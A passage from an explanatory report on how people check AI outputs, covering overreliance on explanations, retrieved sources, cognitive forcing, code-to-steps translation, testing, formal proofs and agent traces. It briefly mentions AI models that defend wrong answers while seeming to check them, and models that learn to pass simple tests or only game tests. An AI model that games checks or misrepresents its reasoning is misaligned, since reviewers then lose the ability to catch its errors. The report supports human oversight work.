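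The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the classification themselves, after the results were known. In one of the five successes, the chatbot experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people may have beaten the AI without any skill at judging its answers.

The two accounts are compatible, because Fok and Weld accept that explanations tend to make people agree with an AI and argue only that this agreement rarely improves decisions. The practical question is which effect is stronger when a language model writes the explanation.

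### Full article, retrieved passages or AI explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared explanations and source passages directly. They asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones. One wrong answer placed a study in Alberta, Canada, although the article was about protecting capercaillie, a large woodland bird, in Scotland.

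One group of 54 could open the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that standard search software chose for sharing the most relevant words with the answer. The third group saw an explanation from a language model and had no access to the article.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
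| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong (calculated) | 11% | 9% | 21% |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.08). The differences in acceptance are not, and together the two measures reveal how many wrong answers each group let through. Let A be the share of answers accepted, C the accuracy and q the share of answers that are wrong. As before, f is the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. Then

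A = qf + (1 − q)(1 − r)

C = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − r)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes r:

A − C = q(2f − 1), so f = (A − C + q) / 2q

For the group with AI explanations, f = (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.30) / 0.60, or about 60%. The same calculation gives 26% for the group with the full article and 19% for the group with the three paragraphs. These estimates assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in each group. If the true share were 28% or 32%, they would change by at most about two percentage points.

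Irons and colleagues plot accuracy on the wrong answers separately. Their tests confirm that people with AI explanations were much less accurate on these answers than people with the full article (by 1.18 standard deviations) or the paragraphs (by 1.78). The calculated gaps of 33 and 40 percentage points would match these results if the standard deviation among participants were about 28 and 23 points, respectively, which is plausible because each person saw only four or five wrong answers.

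Out of every 100 answers, people with the full article would approve about eight wrong ones and reject six correct ones. People with the paragraphs would approve six wrong ones and reject 11 correct ones, while people with AI explanations would approve 18 wrong ones and reject one correct one. If a wrong approval costs £100 and a needless rejection £10, the mistakes would cost about £850 with the full article, £690 with the paragraphs and £1,800 with the explanations. The paragraphs also cut the time by 28%.

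Three retrieved paragraphs may not contain everything needed to confirm an answer, which could explain the false rejections. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to reject an answer they can't confirm. For short facts such as a location, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with an AI explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate with the article than with the paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers decided to split the answers by type while exploring the data, so the result needs confirmation.

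People in the explanation group trusted the AI that wrote the answers more than the other groups did, but they didn't trust their supporting information more than the other groups trusted theirs. They were just as confident in their judgments as the others, so they didn't realize they were missing more errors.

The experiment has a serious weakness. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had instructed that AI to justify each answer. Participants therefore had good reason to believe that the AI had checked the answers it supported. An AI instructed to check the answers would probably have flagged many of the wrong ones, and people would then have accepted fewer of them. The 60% figure applies to explanations that defend an answer while appearing to check it.

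The figure may be too low in another respect. The AI sometimes ignored its instructions and wrote that a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept these explanations. If it did this for a quarter of the wrong answers and participants rejected all of those, they accepted about 79% of the wrong answers it defended.

The experiment also had no group without support, so it can't show whether the explanations raised acceptance or the article and the paragraphs lowered it.

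### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) divided 80 people into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge whether 20 claims were true. Half of the claims were false, and all came from a game in which people write statements designed to fool others. The first group had no support. The second saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the third saw an explanation by GPT-3.5, which was given the same paragraphs and judged 78% of the claims correctly. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and the fifth saw two AI explanations, one for the claim and one against it.

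| Accuracy | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with explanations (74%) and with paragraphs (73%), and explanations took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But people followed the explanation on 65% of the claims the AI got wrong, and they did worse on those claims than people with no help. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, although the quotations or the reasoning could be wrong. Others said they trusted the AI because they knew nothing about the topic.

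Adding the paragraphs to the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy on the claims the AI got wrong. People apparently read the paragraphs, since they spent 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with the paragraphs alone. One possible reason is that the explanation influenced how they interpreted the paragraphs, but the study was too small to establish this, with 16 people per group.

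The comparison between paragraphs and explanations is less controlled than the one by Irons and colleagues. People who saw only paragraphs didn't know the AI's verdict, so some of the overreliance may come from seeing a verdict rather than from the explanation. The paragraphs also contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims, and both the AI and the participants made more mistakes when evidence was missing.

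The better choice also depends on how often the AI is right. If the accuracy figures in the table stayed the same, people would be more accurate with explanations than with paragraphs whenever the AI was right on more than about 70% of claims. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, their accuracy would be about 84% with explanations and 78% with paragraphs. However, they would still approve 65% of the AI's errors with explanations, compared with 46% with paragraphs.

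Fok and Weld might not call this overreliance, because they argue that it is appropriate to follow an AI whenever it is more likely to be right than the person, even if it turns out to be wrong in a particular case. That is a reasonable way to judge the person's strategy, but it is little help to an organisation that employs a reviewer to catch rare, expensive errors, since a reviewer who always follows the AI catches none.

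### Links that people rarely open

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and links to sources separately and together. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

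| People who agreed with Theta | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

All the figures for wrong answers are high because of how the researchers chose the questions. The wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones, so people accepted most of them even without support.

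Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, as the trust account predicts. Sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. When sources and an explanation appeared together, much of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers disappeared.

Most of the 308 participants (189) never opened a source link, while 45 opened at least one for every question that had links. People corrected 37% of Theta's wrong answers when they opened a link and 24% when they did not. Part of this gap may exist because more careful people are more likely to click.

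A link can also raise trust without anyone opening it. Some participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking them. This trust did little harm in the experiment, because the links were real and mostly led to accurate pages. Kim and colleagues warn that irrelevant or invented sources could, like a weak explanation, make a wrong answer look reliable.

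In the study by Irons and colleagues, participants needed only one click to see the three paragraphs beside the answer, whereas Kim's participants had to find the relevant passage on another website. Irons and colleagues also excluded the results of people who had hardly used the supporting information. Their results therefore show how passages can help people who read them, while Kim's show how many people may not read them.

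A contradiction in an explanation can reveal that the answer is wrong, but people often accept the answer anyway. Three of Kim's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. The difference is based on only three questions with contradictory explanations, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

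In Si's study too, when people with only an explanation correctly rejected the AI's verdict, they most often did so because the explanation contradicted itself (41% of cases). Kim and colleagues propose software that looks for contradictions and highlights them, which U-Lens already attempts. But if better models contradict themselves less often when they are wrong, people will have fewer of these clues.

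### Arguments for both sides

An explanation that supports one answer gives the reader no reason to consider another. Si and colleagues therefore had the AI argue both that each claim was true and that it was false, without showing its own verdict. With both arguments instead of a single explanation, people's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims the AI had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims it had got right. These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 69%, which is lower than with a single explanation, although people accepted fewer of the AI's errors.

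One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The argument against it included his correct rank, fifth. The argument for it repeated that he ranked third and cited Wikipedia. A reader with no other source can't tell which rank is correct. Reading two arguments helps when one is visibly weaker, but it doesn't provide evidence that either is true.

Participants most often chose the side that seemed more convincing (42% of cases). In another 27%, both texts supported the same answer because the model had failed to argue for the other side. Some of the benefit therefore came from the model's inability to defend a false answer, and a more capable model might defend one better.

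Bansal and colleagues tested software that highlighted evidence for two answers when the AI was unsure, but only for the recommended answer when it was confident. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. Doubting the AI improves accuracy only if people can then work out the right answer. The method also doesn't help people catch mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

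### Displayed reasoning

Many AI systems can show the steps of their reasoning, which gives people something more specific to check than a general justification. The layout of these steps can affect how well people find errors. In Zhou and colleagues' test of interactive displays for maths solutions, people named the faulty step 85.2% of the time with a diagram and 66.1% with plain text, although both contained the same reasoning.

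The evidence that these displays also save time is weaker. People took 58 to 60 seconds per solution with the interactive versions and 65 seconds with plain text, but no two versions differed significantly. Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, for finding the faulty step and for time. These values are very unlikely to be correct for all three, which suggests a copying error.

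Every error in that study was visible, because each faulty solution contained a planted mistake in one of its steps. A better layout made the mistake easier to find, as the blue line did in the maze, but no layout can reveal something that the model left out.

A model's written reasoning can omit what drove its answer. Kim and colleagues cite several studies that found language models' explanations often don't match the process behind their answers, and others that found models can easily be led to justify false information.

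Whether such omissions matter depends on how people use the reasoning. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation doesn't need to describe the model's real process if it lets people verify the answer. If every step of a maths solution is valid, the answer is correct however the model found it. Omissions matter when someone reads the reasoning as a record of what the model did, for example to find out whether it solved a programming problem or only found a way to pass the tests.

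Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked what they thought of its explanations. Nine considered them at least partly faithful accounts of how the system had reached its answers, in some cases because the explanation had numbered steps or cited a source. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this. Kim and colleagues point out that users cannot reliably tell whether an explanation is faithful without access to the model's internals.

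### Making people think before they accept

Better explanations can make an answer easier to check, but people may still accept it without checking. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by interrupting them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make professionals pause before they act. AI systems can similarly make users wait for the recommendation or ask them for their own answer first.

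Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations alone. According to a summary of the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people also followed fewer of the AI's correct recommendations, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its interface by user ratings would therefore tend to reject the most effective designs. Cognitive forcing mainly benefited people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking.

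Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people who assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) discusses versions of cognitive forcing for language models in which users first read the material, highlight parts of it or form their own view. It also cites evidence that forcing can make people more inclined to follow automated advice, and that physicians grow tired of repeated alerts.

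Another study described in *AI Watchdog* showed people only part of the AI's solution, so that they had to do some of the work. These participants accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but more than people who saw the complete solution. This fits the account in which checking has to take little effort. Hiding part of a solution may encourage people to think, but it also removes steps they could have checked.

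Asking users for their own answer works best when they can produce one. Someone who knows no Lojban can only guess at a translation, and guessing doesn't help them judge the AI's. For users who do have the knowledge, the drawback is mainly time. If an AI is wrong on 5% of outputs and forming an answer takes a minute, a user spends 100 minutes on 100 outputs to catch at most five errors, or at least 20 minutes per error. That may be worthwhile for a diagnosis but not for a routine summary.

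Users may recover some of that time later by evaluating faster, as in the *Who Thinks First?* experiment. Bansal and colleagues suggest another way to save time, in which users answer first and the AI presents an explanation only if it disagrees. People would then focus on cases where at least one of the two answers must be wrong, though errors shared by the user and the AI would get no further check.

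## Tests, plain-language translations and formal proofs

People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have worked out themselves if it is presented in a form they understand. Someone who can't read Python may still be able to follow the same calculation written as spreadsheet steps, or notice that the program gives an absurd result for a familiar case. They still have to use their judgment, but the question they need to answer can be smaller and in more familiar terms.

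### Translating code back into steps

Terry and colleagues use the term "surrogate process" for a simplified version of the AI's process that the user can read and control. One of their examples is a Microsoft Excel add-in that Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) present in *What It Wants Me To Say*. The user types a request, OpenAI's Codex model writes Python code for it, and the add-in runs the code and puts the result in the spreadsheet. The add-in hides the Python from the user and translates it into numbered steps in plain language, which the user can edit and resubmit.

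In the paper's example, a journalist has a table of astronauts with their total hours in space and a list of their missions. She asks the system to "calculate average mission length". Some cells in the new column are empty, so she reads the program's steps. The second step divides the hours by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions. Space Shuttle missions have names like STS-119, so the program counts only Shuttle flights and fails for anyone who never flew on one.

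The empty cells show only some of the errors. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on one Shuttle mission and one Soyuz mission, so his average is 1,653.5 hours per mission. The faulty program would divide by one and return 3,307, which looks reasonable. The journalist can see the cause of both kinds of error in the written step, and changes it to count the commas in the list and add one.

Software does this translation without a language model. It parses the code and works out what kind of thing each part refers to, because the same brackets can mean "take this column" in one place and "take the first character" in another. It then fills in a fixed phrase for each operation, adding one to any position it shows because Python counts from zero.

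A model asked to summarise the same code might describe the request instead, writing that the code divides each astronaut's hours by their number of missions. This would hide the error. The rule-based translator can't make this mistake because its only input is the code. It also gives the same code the same wording every time, so developers can test the rules once and users can rely on them afterwards, whereas each new summary from a model needs its own check. The rules can contain bugs, but a programmer can find and fix them.

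The translator handled only common commands, and it failed to produce steps for 13 of the 159 queries in the study. Turning steps back into code is less reliable, because Codex writes the new code. When Liu and colleagues fed unedited steps back into the system, the new code gave the same result as the original about 85% of the time. Users who edit a step therefore also need to read the new steps.

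They also have to judge whether the steps make sense. "Count STS" is a faithful translation, but it helps only people who know, or notice in the table, that some missions have other names.

### What users did with the translated steps

Liu and colleagues gave 24 people three spreadsheet tasks. Half used the translated steps, and the other half used an interface that encouraged them to break the task into steps themselves, say what kind of result they expected and avoid terms that needed background knowledge. Everyone solved every task. People with the translated steps took about 33 minutes and the others about 28, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups also didn't differ significantly in their number of attempts or in their ratings of effort and usability.

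The two groups did differ in how they handled wrong results. One task was to find houses that met three conditions, and the program often applied only one or two. People who could read the steps were more likely to recognise this as a partial answer and build on it. Across all tasks, the researchers classed 19 of this group's 159 queries as moving on to a next step, compared with seven of the other group's 134. The evidence is modest because the two researchers who classified the changes to queries initially agreed on only 57% of them, and each participant contributed many queries.

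In another task, participants had to find how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won. One participant received a program that instead counted the games played in New Orleans. Either number would look plausible in a cell, but the participant saw the mistake immediately because the steps referred to the "Host City" column.

The study can't show whether the steps reduce false acceptance, because nobody finished with a wrong answer. The tables had only about 25 rows, so people could also check the results by eye. The study didn't test a table with 50,000 rows, where translated steps should matter more. Participants said the steps increased their trust in the results, but the same was true of the AI explanations that led people to accept more wrong answers.

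### Running the program

Users can also run a program and look at what it does instead of reading its code. They can do this safely in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the program can't damage anything outside. For example, a café owner might ask an AI for a program that calculates how long each employee worked by subtracting the start time from the end time, then run it and look at the hours it reports.

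| Shift | Hours worked | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 to 17:00 | 8 | 8 |
| 08:30 to 12:00 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 13:00 to 21:00 | 8 | 8 |
| 22:00 to 06:00 | 8 | −16 |

An owner who tries only the first three shifts will approve the program. One who also tries the fourth will ask for a correction, and the AI might add 24 hours whenever the answer is negative. The new version passes all four tests but is still wrong on two nights a year, because the same night shift lasts nine hours when the clocks go back and seven when they go forward.

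If an error affects a share *b* of inputs, the chance that *n* random tests include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − b)^n

Two nights in 365 is about 0.5%. A hundred night shifts on random dates would have a 42% chance of including at least one of those nights, and raising the chance to 95% would take about 545 shifts. *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug*, by the software verification company Theorem, makes the same point about large software projects, where testing budgets are limited and customers end up finding the rare cases. Theorem proposes a technique that requires much smaller increases in effort as bugs become rarer.

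Even a well-chosen input exposes an error only if the tester knows the correct output. An owner who tests the night the clocks change but works out the hours by subtraction will get eight, as the program does, and mark it correct. An AI that writes both the program and its tests can repeat the same oversight in both. A model trained on the approval of people who run only simple tests may learn to pass those tests and little else.

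Many respondents to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* said they checked AI code more deeply, for example by running it, but the survey didn't measure how many errors they caught. Passing the tests can also be misleading, as with the base-7 program in the experiment on highlighted code.

### Stating a rule instead of choosing examples

Property-based testing makes testers less dependent on well-chosen examples. The tester states a rule that should hold for every input, and software generates many inputs to look for violations. For the café's program, one rule could be that nobody works a negative number of hours. The first version would break this rule as soon as the software generated a night shift. The second version would pass, because seven, eight and nine hours are all positive.

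In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an AI agent infer such rules from existing code. The agent found bugs in widely used packages, including NumPy and Pandas. The researchers checked the findings extensively by hand before reporting them, so people still had to decide whether a broken rule indicated a real bug.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that suggests how much a stated rule can help. The researchers gave an AI model old versions of four programs containing 21 known logic bugs, which are cases where software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow.

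| Bugs found by Claude Mythos 5 | Source code only | Source code and the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Writing informal proofs of correctness | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing (trying huge numbers of generated inputs) | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

Anthropic's later models had memorized most of the older bugs from their training data, which may have inflated the results. But the bugs and the model were the same in both columns, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain the large gains. A stronger objection is that the researchers knew which rule each bug broke, and stating that rule gave the reviewer a big hint. Someone checking a new program would have to think of the right rule without knowing where the error was. The experiment also measured only how much a stated rule helps an AI reviewer, which reads code much better than most users do.

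### What a proof checker does

Tests check only a sample of the possible inputs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover them all. As Terry and colleagues point out, no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program is correct. But a person or an AI may find a proof that a particular program is correct, and a machine can then check that proof.

Lean, which Microsoft began developing in the early 2010s, is a programming language for writing formal proofs. A small part of the software, called the kernel, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, because if a model invents a step, the kernel rejects it and the model tries again.

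As with the spreadsheet translator, people can examine the kernel once instead of examining every proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that a kernel bug in the summer of 2026 briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers.

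Proof checkers can verify proofs that are too long for anyone to read in practice. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

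### What the person still has to read

A proof checker confirms that a formal statement is true, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. For example, there could be a valid proof that the café's first program returns the end time minus the start time for every possible shift, including night shifts. The proof would not reveal that the program is wrong for night shifts, because the statement it proves contains the same mistake.

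*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct, a cryptography company, had Claude write Lean proofs for its work. Most of the human labour went into the definitions and statements, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. A theorem may take only a few lines, but a full cryptographic protocol can require someone to audit a thousand lines of Lean. The team had Claude build a document that showed each formal statement next to its English version. They found this much easier to review, and the whole process easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. They didn't measure how many mismatches they caught, and the layout helps only people who can read Lean.

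For a famous theorem, a trusted formal statement may already exist. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Software confirmed that the theorem Claude proved matched the version in Mathlib, the mathematical library that Lean users share. A program written for one business, such as a particular café's payroll program, has no official statement in a shared library to check against.

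An AI can also write the statement. ScienceToStartup summarises a study in which Claude wrote "arguably valid" formal specifications for 98.8% of a set of programming problems. Only 81.3% also passed the benchmark's own scoring, which is based on equivalence with a reference answer. The gap suggests that even specialists can disagree about whether a specification is right. A user who can't read the specification would face the original problem again, this time in judging the specification rather than the program.

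The statement also relies on assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation describes a verification project that depends on four axioms, which are claims that Lean accepts without proof. One is that a communication feature of the simulated computer is switched off. That assumption may be harmless, but if an axiom contradicts the others, Lean will accept a proof of anything, so someone has to read them all.

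Other errors lie outside what the proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of a verified version of zlib, a data compression program. The tests found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that runs Lean programs. The proof assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specification, model and assumptions becomes the hard part. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the work that people still have to do, but their examples support the claim. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people mean very different things by "formally verified", so the label is of little use to someone who can't find out what the proof established.

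### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced the largest application of this approach to ordinary software. Working with Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

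Each library already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed it generated data and check for crashes. A typical fuzz test shows only that the library did not crash on the data it received. Claude turned these tests into formal statements that the same test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a proof checker like Lean, checked them. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина reports in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") that the proofs cover 239 entry points (places where a program can call a library) and run to about 180 million lines. They are about the compiled code that a processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly.

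The exact limits matter to anyone who uses one of these libraries:

| The proofs cover | They leave open |
|---|---|
| Specified security properties, such as the absence of memory errors | Whether the library gives the right answer |
| The test program's way of calling the library | Other programs that use it differently |
| Inputs up to a set size | Larger inputs |
| Programs that do one thing at a time (single-threaded) and have all their code built in (statically linked) | Most other ways of building and running software |
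| RISC-V processors and a mathematical model of Linux | Code compiled for other processors, and differences between the model and real Linux |

An image library that returned a black rectangle for every photograph could satisfy the first row. Most phones and laptops don't use RISC-V processors, so the proofs don't directly cover the code compiled for them.

The project still provides some of the best evidence on the limits of testing. Claude found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, and fixed them before proving the repaired code. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Repairs to the source code can help users on any processor.

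Before AI, verification on this scale took too much work to be practical. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, a 2026 essay, reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. The comparison is inexact because the seL4 proof established that the code does what its specification says, which is a much stronger result than the absence of certain crashes.

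### The Jacobian counterexample

Some results are easy to verify but hard to understand. One is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the AI model Claude Fable helped find and Alpöge announced in July 2026.

The conjecture concerns maps that turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near a point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, no two points very close to it land in the same place. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points land in the same place, however far apart, and another map of the same kind reverses the first.

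The counterexample works in three dimensions. With *w* = 1 + *xy*, it turns the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) into a point with these coordinates:

- first: w³z + y²w(4 + 3xy)
- second: y + 3xw²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking it takes two steps. The first is to show that two different points land in the same place. For (0, 0, −1/4), *w* is 1 and every term containing *x* or *y* disappears, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), both *w* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2. The coordinates are then

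- first: −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- second: −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- third: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

so both points land on (−1/4, 0, 0). A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), lands there too.

The second step is to compute the determinant, which is −2 everywhere. This takes more algebra but no new ideas. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the example with the proof checker Isabelle on the day it was announced. Nobody had to question whether the statement was the right one, because mathematicians had agreed on it long before.

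None of this explains why the example works. The mathematician Terence Tao addressed this a day later in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog *What's new*. He noted that the determinant of such a map could have more than a thousand terms besides the constant (1,329 by his formula, although he prints 1,299), all of which must cancel. A polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed.

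Tao rebuilt the example by multiplying simple expressions. A linear expression times a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear expression, with the other two multiplied to form the quadratic. There are therefore three ways to produce the same cubic, which is why three points land in the same place.

Tao also requires that the linear and quadratic expressions never share a root, a value at which both are zero. A small change to the cubic then moves its roots only slightly, so it stays clear which root belongs to the linear expression, and nearby points therefore remain distinct.

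The last step is to show that the pairs of expressions, after one particular restriction, are equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Without the restriction, this isn't true in general. Tao proves the equivalence by calculation and writes that he lacks "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. He had verified the whole example but understood only most of it. He also disclosed that he had discussed the problem with an AI chatbot, an example of AI helping someone understand a result that AI had helped produce.

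By checking the example, a mathematician can confirm that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Tao's account also shows which ingredients to vary when looking for other examples, which the formula alone doesn't show. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

### Proofs that people could not check

The Kepler conjecture posed the opposite difficulty, since its statement is easy to understand but its proof was hard to check. It says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on extensive computer calculations. As Terry and colleagues recount, the journal *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who worked on it for four years and concluded that they couldn't certify it. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to write the entire proof in a form that proof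 checkers could verify.

The four-colour theorem has a similar history. It says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes Georges Gonthier's 2005 formal proof, which took about 60,000 lines of Rocq. In both cases, a machine settled a verification question that human readers had found difficult.

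The first readers of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis didn't understand it either. In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the Associated Press quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who asked himself whether a computer-checked proof meant he understood it and answered, "Not yet." He expects the proof to satisfy him but says he still has to do the work. Alpöge, who presented the proof, said the argument was complete but he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics around it.

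If the proof checker Lean verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could rely on that check to use the result in other proofs. But to adapt the method to a different problem, they would need to understand how the proof works, which Lean's check doesn't explain.

### Advice, policy and forecasts

All these methods need a definition of a correct output. Mathematics has had agreed rules for centuries, but correctness is harder to define for software. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to specify how a program should behave before an AI can verify it, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it. For much of what people ask an AI, nobody could write such a specification.

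Suppose a town council asks an AI whether to close its high street to cars. The council could test the traffic calculations in a sandbox and translate them into plain-language steps. A proof checker could confirm that the recommendation follows from the assumptions. But the council is mainly unsure about those assumptions, such as how many drivers would take the bus, or how much lost trade a quieter street is worth. A valid proof would not settle those questions, and its precision might make the recommendation look better supported than it is.

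Forecasts can usually be checked against what happens, but only after the decision they were meant to inform, and one outcome is little evidence of a forecast's quality. An 80% forecast isn't wrong just because the event didn't happen. Even if an AI's 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated and independent, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer out of ten will come true. Some forecasts are never tested. If the council leaves the street open, it will never learn whether the forecast of what would follow a closure was right.

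Personal advice depends on what the person wants, which they may not have worked out. Someone deciding whether to leave a job can check the pension figures and the notice period in the contract, but no test or proof can settle whether they will be glad they left.

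## Reviewing the work of AI agents

When an AI agent carries out a task, its answer depends on a long series of actions. Suppose someone asks a web agent for the cheapest student flat in Detroit. The agent has to open a property site, enter the city, switch on a student filter, sort the results by price and pick the first one. Its reply may be a single address, which doesn't show whether the agent searched the right city, switched on the filter, or missed a cheaper flat on a site it never opened.

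Most agent systems therefore show a trace, a record of the agent's plans, actions and stated reasons, often with screenshots. Users can follow the trace while the agent works or read it afterwards.

### Watching a run or checking it afterwards

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists five ways to keep control of an agent during a run. The user can preview the plan, confirm individual steps, pause the agent or take over from it, and read its reasons for an action. The system can also favour actions that are easy to undo, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. These methods can prevent harm, but most of them take up attention that the user hoped to save. Reviewing a finished run leaves the user free while the agent works, but it is too late to stop a payment the agent has already made.

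*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, sometimes watched it, and reviewed the result. They talked most about the final review and rarely watched a run closely. One likely reason is that they gave the agents small tasks, which ended quickly. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ.

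In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped an agent's displayed reasoning because reading it took too much time or attention. One said that following it closely turned them from a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

### The aquarium task

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web agent of the same name, which Microsoft researchers built around human supervision. Users can edit the plan before the agent starts, take over the browser during the run and check the result at the end. The system also asks for approval before it does anything irreversible.

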